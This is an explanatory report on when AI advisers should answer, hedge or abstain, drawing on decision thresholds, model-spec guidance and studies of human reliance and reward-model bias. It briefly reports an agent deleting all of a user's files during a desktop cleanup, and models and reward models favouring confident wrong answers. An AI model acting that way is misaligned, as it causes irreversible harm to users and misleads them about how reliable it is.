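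The adviser can make the same calculation with its own points. Suppose $L = 3$ and it is 60% sure. Answering has an expected score of −0.6 and abstaining scores 0. If a search would leave it 95% sure, searching and then answering has an expected score of 0.8, minus a deduction for the time and money the search takes. Searching is better than answering immediately or abstaining as long as that deduction is less than 0.8. An adviser that is already 97% sure has an expected score of 0.88 without searching, and should just answer.

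Asking the user is especially useful when the adviser is unsure what the question means. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested made more errors when a question was missing its subject, which the user could have supplied in reply to one short query. Queries take up the user's time, though, and the user may not reply for hours. If there are only two plausible readings, the adviser can skip the query and answer both: "Yes if your lease is the standard one, no if it has the pet clause."

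### Forced choices

Sometimes a decision can't be avoided. A parent whose child has a high fever at midnight will either go to hospital or stay at home, and an adviser that declines to comment is in effect leaving them to stay at home. If silence does as much harm as an error, then $a = L$ in the formula above and the threshold is zero, so the adviser should recommend the best option it can find, however unsure it is.

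The best option doesn't always follow from the most likely answer. The trader whose cover costs 10 should hire it even on a dry-looking morning. Similarly, an adviser may think that someone's chest pain is 85% likely to be indigestion and still be right to send them to an emergency department, because a heart attack is so much worse than a wasted evening. It can recommend this firmly while saying that indigestion is the more likely cause. Giving only its best guess ("this sounds like indigestion") would answer the question but would be dangerous advice.

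### Actions that cannot be undone

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. An agent that acts on a wrong belief can do damage before anyone reads its hedges. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to clean up their desktop and it deletes all their files.

Suppose that deleting an unwanted file earns 1 point and permanently deleting a needed one loses 99. The threshold for deleting is then 99% confidence that the file is unwanted. An agent that is 97% sure would lose 2 points on average by deleting it. It could look for more evidence or move the file to an archive folder instead. If archiving a needed file loses only 1 point, because the user can fetch it back, the threshold drops to 50%, and the expected score rises to +0.94 even though the agent is still only 97% sure.

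Very high thresholds also depend on confidence figures that are hard to verify. Out of 100 decisions made at 99% confidence, a calibrated agent makes about one mistake, and an agent that is right only 97% of the time makes about three. It takes several hundred decisions to distinguish the two reliably. An agent therefore has good reason to take a reversible step or ask for permission rather than try to judge whether 98% is enough.

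Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the model should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that under the October 2026 version, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. But users can now override OpenAI's rules on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before.

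### Answers made of many claims

An adviser can be confident in each claim it makes and still have good reason to doubt the reply as a whole. A reply about filing a tax return may contain twenty claims, each 95% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If every claim depends on the same reading of one tax rule, the claims are all right or all wrong, and the chance is closer to 95%.

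The probability that the adviser should compare with the threshold depends on how the user will use the reply. If one wrong step would spoil the return, the adviser should use the probability that everything is right. If the user will pick out one or two facts, it should compare each claim's probability with the threshold separately.

The claims in a reply are seldom equally doubtful. If a reply makes ten independent claims, nine of them 99% likely to be right and one 60% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 55%. Without the weak claim, it would be 91%. Hedging only the weak claim leaves the user with one claim to check, instead of the ten that a general warning at the top of the reply would leave. With $L = 3$, stating the weak claim flatly has an expected score of −0.6, so the adviser should not do so, but that is no reason to hold back the other nine.

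### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The companies' published rules give no formula, but one of them is almost the same as the test for a useful hedge. A rule of thumb in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is that the model should communicate uncertainty when, and only when, it would or should influence the user's behaviour. OpenAI also lists expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose.

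The same version ranks answers, hedges and abstentions but doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, so the ranking alone can't produce a threshold. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is $4p-3$ for committing and $1.8p-1$ for hedging. The model should then abstain below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and commit above 91%. If it couldn't hedge, it should abstain below 75% and commit above that. The option to hedge therefore replaces some abstentions and some confident answers with hedged ones.

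OpenAI's ranking fits the threshold rule less well when the model is probably wrong but its guess could still be useful. Under those scores, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.46, so the model should withhold it. But a user with a low threshold might want to act on a 30% chance that a mole is cancerous. The ranking puts all hedged wrong answers in one category, so if the mole turns out to be harmless, "I think it's cancerous" and "there's a 30% chance it's cancerous" count the same. This is stricter than the user's interests justify if the model can give probabilities.

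In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that specific instructions don't cover. One of the five, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

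Under the rule, the adviser supplies the probabilities and the user judges how bad each outcome would be. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the October text fit the user's side of this well. If a user might regret a choice, the model can raise overlooked consequences, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings, and ask for clarification when it needs to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. For hedging, the difficult cases are those close to the threshold.

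Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant, but considers needless caveats a fault of over-cautious models. It also treats failing to help as a real downside, so abstaining scores below zero, which lowers the threshold for answering. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* includes a passage in which Anthropic argues that honesty is even more important for Claude than for a person because of Claude's position and influence. The table of traders gives one reason to agree. A family doctor can learn what each patient stands to lose, but a model that advises millions of people will meet users with every threshold, so any error in its stated confidence will mislead some of them.

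Both companies leave the model to judge how serious a mistake would be. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow the spec.

### Whether models respond to the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested an easier version of the task, in which the model doesn't have to guess the penalty for an error. They told ten models from 2025 that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose a stated number of points, and the word "ABSTAIN" would score 0. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the confidence threshold for answering ranged from 9% to 99%. The researchers also required the models to state their confidence, but never told them the threshold. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). For GSM8K and Humanity's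 Last Exam, the team used 128 questions at each penalty.

The models answered nearly everything, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they should have become less willing to answer as the penalty rose. At penalties of up to 5 points, most decisions agreed with the threshold rule, because following the rule usually meant answering anyway. From 10 points upwards, where the rule requires at least 91% confidence to answer, agreement fell sharply on the two harder sets of questions. A second prompt instructing the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

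The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program, rather than the model itself, had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The figures below cover four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by $1+L$, so the worst possible score is close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule enforced |
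|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest case of a model failing to act on its stated confidence. It answered with an average confidence of 51% when the rule required at least 91%. Enforcing the rule removed nearly all of its losses. All ten models improved on these questions, by 0.31 to 0.69. The gains were much smaller on GPQA Diamond, at 0.02 to 0.16 averaged over all the penalties, because the models got far more of those questions right.

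Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful confidence figures and failed to use them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' stated confidence was also far too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.499 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.841 for GPT-4.1 mini. Even with the rule enforced, all ten models scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own choices matched the rule most often, probably because its stated confidence was so often high enough to justify answering, but it had the worst score of the ten when the rule was enforced.

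The study doesn't show whether the strongest current models do better, because most of the ten it tested were small or fast versions. A model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal signal governs its decision to answer. For models like these, though, a developer could have the surrounding software apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to do it. The software would first have to correct the stated confidence using a record of how often the model is right, because a 91% threshold does little good if the model reports 95% confidence when it is guessing.

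## How people read and act on confident and hedged advice

The trader in the rain example took every forecast at face value. Real people have to work out what an adviser means by "probably" or "I think" before deciding whether to follow the advice, check it or ignore it, so even a calibrated adviser can mislead them through its choice of words.

### What "likely" means to different readers

Psychologists study verbal probabilities by asking people to put a percentage on each phrase or to rank phrases from least to most probable. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that each person tends to read a phrase consistently, but that readings vary widely between people. "Likely" may mean a chance of at least 50% to one reader and at least 75% to another. Some studies find that the same person's reading also shifts with context, such as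 how common the event seems.

These differences do harm even when the adviser's own probabilities are right. Suppose an adviser says "likely" about events that happen 75% of the time, and half its readers take the word to mean 75% and half 50%. For the second group, the forecast has a calibration error of 0.0625 (0.25 squared). The average over all readers is about 0.031, which is higher than the timid rain adviser's 0.026.

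According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, when probabilities are expressed in words, people underestimate the high ones and overestimate the low ones, and some even reverse the intended order of the phrases. A calibrated adviser who uses words can therefore seem underconfident.

Organisations that issue many forecasts try to fix the meanings of probability phrases in advance. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out the scales used by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical ranges for everyday usage, based on a meta-analysis of how people match phrases to numbers.

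| Phrase | EFSA | IPCC | NATO | Everyday usage (Eikema and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | 90–100% | Over 90% ("highly likely") | 80–90% |

An event with an 85% chance is "likely" on all three official scales but "very likely" in everyday usage. A reader who doesn't know the official scales will probably take "likely" to mean a lower probability than the writer intended.

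Giving readers a table that converts probability phrases into numerical ranges helps only slightly, according to EFSA's guidance. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such tables. One format in its online experiment with 924 people printed the range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", so readers didn't have to look it up.

People also disagree about how certain phrases such as "I think" sound. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three people in each of five languages rate the certainty of a model's phrases, then grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. "I think" counted as weak and "it is most likely" as moderate. Agreement was 0.45 among the English raters and 0.26 among the Mandarin raters, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1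 is perfect agreement.

### What a number adds and what it loses

Giving a probability as a number removes most of the variation in how people interpret words like "likely", because 75% is the same figure for everyone. It also lets people compare the probability with their own threshold for acting, which they can't do reliably with a word.

People may disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans who used AI tools at least weekly and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched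 between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact.

People can also confuse the probability that a claim is true with a probability inside the claim. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Similarly, an adviser that is 95% sure a food raises the risk of cancer is not saying that 95% of people who eat it will get cancer. The adviser can make the difference clear by saying, "I'm 95% sure that this raises the risk, but only slightly."

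Numbers work less well for people who are uncomfortable with them, and words are easier to grasp. An adviser can give both, as in "probably, about 75%". The adviser can also say what the figure refers to, which would have helped the people Warren and colleagues interviewed.

### Matching a model's words to its uncertainty

Eikema and colleagues devised *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, a method that trains a model to hedge in line with its own consistency, without an answer key. They drew ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 questions and measured its confidence in each answer as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. If six of the nine did not contradict it, the confidence was 67% and the matching hedge was "likely". A second model added the hedge to the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the hedged answers. After training, the model can produce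 a suitable hedge in a single reply, without first generating ten answers.

The researchers scored each answer by measuring the gap between how decisive it sounded and how consistent the model was, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting that gap from 1. They averaged these scores so that each level of consistency counted equally. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and one whose wording always matches its consistency scores 1.

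The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, scored 0.52 before training. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The training matches hedges to the model's consistency, so a model that always repeats a popular misconception learns to call it "certain". Some of the wording is also awkward. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. That may fit a guess with a 25% chance of being right, but most people would read it as a denial. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would convey the same probability and still offer an answer.

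Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a record of right and wrong answers to correct the wording. Because readers may disagree about what a phrase means, they give each phrase a curve that shows how readings spread between 0 and 1, rather than a single probability. The curve's mean, $\mu$, is the average reading, and its *concentration* is higher the more closely readers agree.

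Their method leaves the model itself unchanged and edits each reply afterwards. It estimates how confident the reply sounds, then corrects the mean with the formula

$$\log\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w\,\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b,$$

where the numbers $w$ and $b$ come from the record of past answers. If $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, for example, a reply that sounds 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) should sound 75% sure (odds of 3 to 1). The software then looks up phrases with a similar mean and spread, and a language model rewrites the reply with their help.

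In tests on five open-weight models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But the readings behind the phrase list came from language models rather than people, so the method still needs a test on human readers, whose disagreements were the reason for using curves.

Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66% on a new measure, *Faithfulness Divergence*. It multiplies the concentration by how far the curve would have to move once a reader learns whether the answer was right. A wrong answer therefore scores worse if nearly everyone read it as confident.

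The measure can reward understatement. If an answer is 90% likely to be right and the phrases have a concentration of 20, a phrase that readers take to mean 90% has an expected divergence of about 0.46. A phrase that they take to mean 75% scores better, at about 0.29. The improvement in calibration error is therefore the more reliable evidence that the method works.

A simpler approach would be to give a language model the probability and ask it for a suitable phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested a version of this by giving nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer and having them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually gave the same phrase for the same forecast, but they did not reliably choose phrases that implied a higher likelihood as the probability rose. They were even worse at describing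 how precise a forecast was. Supplying exact figures instead of raw samples did not fix the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. If the list of phrases is fixed, a developer can avoid the problem with a lookup table.

### When an adviser answers and should not

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline any question, but only some could consult an AI model.

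The researchers deliberately set up the advice to be wrong by choosing questions about details that rarely appear in online text and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In four of the experiments, participants saw answers that the researchers had recorded from the model in advance. Stronger models often got the same questions right, except for the hardest one.

In the second experiment, with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined 3%. The table covers the later experiments, in which some groups had no money at stake. Pooling those groups gives the often-quoted fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Participants in the other groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

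| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: without AI → with AI | Correct answers: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of any stakes | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
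| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. They also felt more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 without AI.

When money was at stake, people consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they still answered far too often. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. People in the last experiment would have lost nothing by declining every question, but the percentages imply that over the six questions they lost an average of about 4 cents without AI and about 39 cents with it.

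These figures show how much damage an adviser can do by answering when it should abstain, but not how people would treat an adviser that is usually right, which would often be sensible to follow. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't vary how confident the AI sounded, so their experiments can't show whether saying "I'm not sure" would have prevented some of the errors.

Rathi and colleagues varied the wording of an AI's replies. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the start of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each person did 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

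People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may take a hedge as less of a warning. Translating an English hedge word for word can therefore change how much doubt it conveys.

The researchers estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong by multiplying these rates by how often such answers were wrong in a separate test. The estimates were 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Both models date from 2024, and current models make fewer errors on questions like these.

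High reliance is not always excessive. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so relying on two-thirds of them may be reasonable if looking things up takes effort. Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time, so relying on 79% of them would be a mistake.

A friendly tone can also make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

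An icon warning that the information might be wrong did not by itself reduce trust, which fits the earlier point about fixed disclaimers. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Some of them had chosen to click and may have been more sceptical from the start.

### Hedges on wrong answers and on right ones

A hedge can reduce people's trust in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle task to separate these two effects. A person described a puzzle piece, and the AI model GPT-4.1 picked a piece and placed it on a board the person could not see. The task was difficult because several pieces might fit a description such as "the pink piece".

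The researchers showed each of 210 people in the United Kingdom one of five versions of these recordings. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions and said whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
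|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the errors and nowhere else | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When people had only the original message, they accepted right and wrong placements equally often. Adding a description of the piece helped a good deal, even though the description expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. An adviser can do something similar by stating how it has interpreted a question.

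The best-targeted hedges relied on the researchers knowing which placements were wrong. Acceptance of wrong placements with a hedge was 34%, compared with 59% when the same placements had only a description. Acceptance of correct placements hardly changed.

A real adviser doesn't have that knowledge, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the uncertainty that GPT-4.1 reported when asked. Of those hedges, 29 fell on errors and 13 on correct placements. That put 69% of the hedges on errors, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. On the correct placements, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though this drop rests on just 13 placements and the researchers did not test it separately for significance. On the errors, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that chance could explain.

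If each placement counts equally, these 42 hedges would prevent about five wrong acceptances per participant and cause about five wrong rejections. They would be worth including only if accepting an error did more harm than rejecting a correct placement. The effect on people depends on how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which AUROC measures. The unprompted hedges in the earlier test of five open-weight models had an AUROC of only 0.56, so they are probably more like these poorly placed hedges than the ideal ones.

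The participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. People who had to finish the puzzle themselves might check more carefully, or tire of hedges and stop reading them.

### Confidence labels on a chatbot's answer

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources with confident or doubtful wording, while others had no such indicator.

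The indicators had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the marks without regard to whether the answers were right, so the marks could not have helped anyone spot errors, and the experiment measures only how much they changed people's opinions. People trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with verbal labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

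Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence mark, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The average drop was larger among those who had seen a high-confidence mark. An adviser that sounds sure may therefore lose more trust when someone catches its mistake, but many people never find out that an answer was wrong.

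The experiment measured opinions, not decisions. A small change in a rating could still affect whether someone who was unsure about calling a doctor makes the call, while someone who would have called anyway might do so even after a large change.

### What underconfidence costs

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of overconfident and underconfident AI advice on the same task. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for a third of participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

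Ten points of overconfidence and ten points of underconfidence reduced people's accuracy gains by similar amounts. With the calibrated AI, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points between their first and final choices. It rose by 7.2 points with the overconfident AI, because people followed more of its wrong suggestions, and by 6.5 points with the underconfident AI, because they rejected more of its right ones.

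Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such. Few could therefore correct the AI's confidence numbers for themselves.

In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. But they also trusted the AI's suggestions less, although these were as accurate as before. They followed fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but rejected more of its right ones, and their final results did not improve significantly. Correcting the AI's stated confidence before people see it may work better than warning them that it is miscalibrated.

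Overconfidence and underconfidence did nearly equal harm in this task because every photograph counted the same. When a wrong answer can injure someone, overconfidence may do much more harm than underconfidence, as it did to the traders with low thresholds.

The experiments described here test for harm from overconfidence much more than harm from vagueness. In the film and health experiments, the AI's advice was wrong or nearly always wrong, so people did best to ignore it, and an adviser that hedged everything would have looked harmless. Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people rely on confident errors, but not how often a hedge discourages people from relying on a right answer. They could estimate this similarly, by multiplying the share of hedged answers that are right by the share of hedged answers that people don't rely on.

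None of these experiments compared a hedged answer with a refusal, so they can't show how much people lose when an adviser withholds a useful best guess. That loss is also hard to see outside the laboratory, because people who never received a good answer may not know there was one, whereas people who follow bad advice may later find out and complain.

### Whether people punish uncertain advisers

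Advisers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them, and earlier research partly supports this fear. People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and they tend to prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones when they can't easily check who was right. If the people who rate AI answers share this preference, training on their ratings could teach the model to favor overconfident answers.

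The psychologists Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. An adviser who says "I'm not sure who will win" and one who says firmly that a team has a 60% chance both acknowledge that the result is uncertain, but only the second gives the listener a probability to use.

In 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that, as an exception, people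 disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

People may like an adviser without doing what it recommends. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether adding a range to a forecast makes people more or less willing to follow it, in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most participants predicted sports results and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Each made a prediction and then saw one from an adviser, usually a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

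In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more willing to follow the advice when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held for both 75% and 95% ranges, whether or not people knew the adviser's track record. The range let people check their own guesses. For example, someone who had predicted 70 points could see that this was well outside the likely totals.

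The pattern also held for both high- and low-quality advice, so a range can make even a poor forecast more persuasive. The ranges came from past data, betting odds or forecasting models, and were reasonably accurate. An AI that invents a narrow range could gain undeserved trust.

For an AI adviser, these results favour "about 70% likely, because the lease has no pet clause" over "I'm not sure, but probably". The first gives a reader more to act on, and people in these studies did not penalise advisers for it. However, most of the advice was about numbers or sports results, and a person asking about a lump on their neck might react differently to a range.

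### Doctors, analysts and officials

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers answering questions outside their work. Doctors, intelligence analysts and policymakers make decisions with more at stake, and they may know their subject well enough to judge an adviser's answer.

Clinicians can misread probabilities despite their expertise. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians often lack formal training in statistical reasoning and struggle to interpret risk estimates. They also cite evidence that expert panels and the public attach different meanings to the same words. A doctor who reads an AI's "unlikely" as 5% may repeat the word to a patient who takes it to mean 25%.

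Intelligence analysts use an agreed vocabulary for probability. The directive for US intelligence agencies that Wintle and colleagues used assigns a numerical range to each phrase, much as NATO's scale does. Analysts can use the scale to write precisely, but the officials who read their reports have to know it too. Similarly, if a developer gives an AI adviser such a scale, users who have never seen it will rely on their own idea of what "likely" means unless the number appears beside the phrase.

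## How training on human preferences changes stated confidence

In preference training, raters compare answers, and their reactions to hedged and confident wording shape what the assistant learns. Overconfidence can arise when raters choose between answers, when the reward model learns from their choices, or when the developer trains the assistant on the reward model's scores.

### What pretraining leaves behind

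A base model can be well calibrated before it is trained on human preferences, even though nobody trained it to be. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed, counting different wordings of the same answer as one. This measure matched accuracy well for base models that answered in a word or a sentence. It was much less reliable for post-trained models and for base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

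Their explanation starts with pretraining. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of many questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the text, so pretraining should make this easy correction. The correction is possible only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is harder when a long chain of reasoning comes first. Preference training rewards whole answers that people like, and nothing in it corrects misplaced probability in this way.

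OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 made the loss of calibration widely known. They compared the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers with its accuracy, and the two matched closely before post-training but not afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats GPT-4 as the first observed case of a general problem.

### What raters mark down

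Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of the problem in four public sets of comparisons. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore mildly disliked hedging and did not favour emphasis. They preferred plain statements, which readers tend to take as confident anyway.

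The counts don't show that raters were wrong to reject hedged answers, because hedged answers may contain more mistakes. But raters are poor at penalising mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors influenced people's overall scores much less than some other faults did.

Better instructions for raters might help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a rubric that an AI rater uses to score how well an answer's confidence fits its correctness, with credit for identifying exactly which part is doubtful, but the rater still has to determine whether the answer is right.

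### What the reward model learns

For each comparison, the usual training procedure adjusts the reward model's scores $R$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that raters prefer the first answer. For example, a gap of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. The formula has no term for correctness, so the reward model can use any feature that helps predict raters' choices, including the absence of a hedge.

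Zhou and colleagues had an open reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply contained only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean a 99.7% chance that raters prefer the plain one. The raters' actual choices were far less lopsided. Fragments without an answer are an unusual test and may exaggerate the effect.

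In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached random confidence scores to complete answers. The answers came from about 3,000 pairs in RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

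| Comparison | Outcome counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better against worse answer, no confidence scores | Chose the better answer | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Chose the better answer | 41% | 64% |
| Same better answer, high against low confidence | Chose high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse answer, high against low confidence | Chose high confidence | 87% | 59% |

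A made-up number made ArmoRM choose the worse answer more often than the better one. Tulu 2 DPO had a milder version of the same bias.

More recent reward models still favor confident wording, even when the answer is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking, on replies such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". An ideal reward model would follow the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, which puts direct wrong answers last. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

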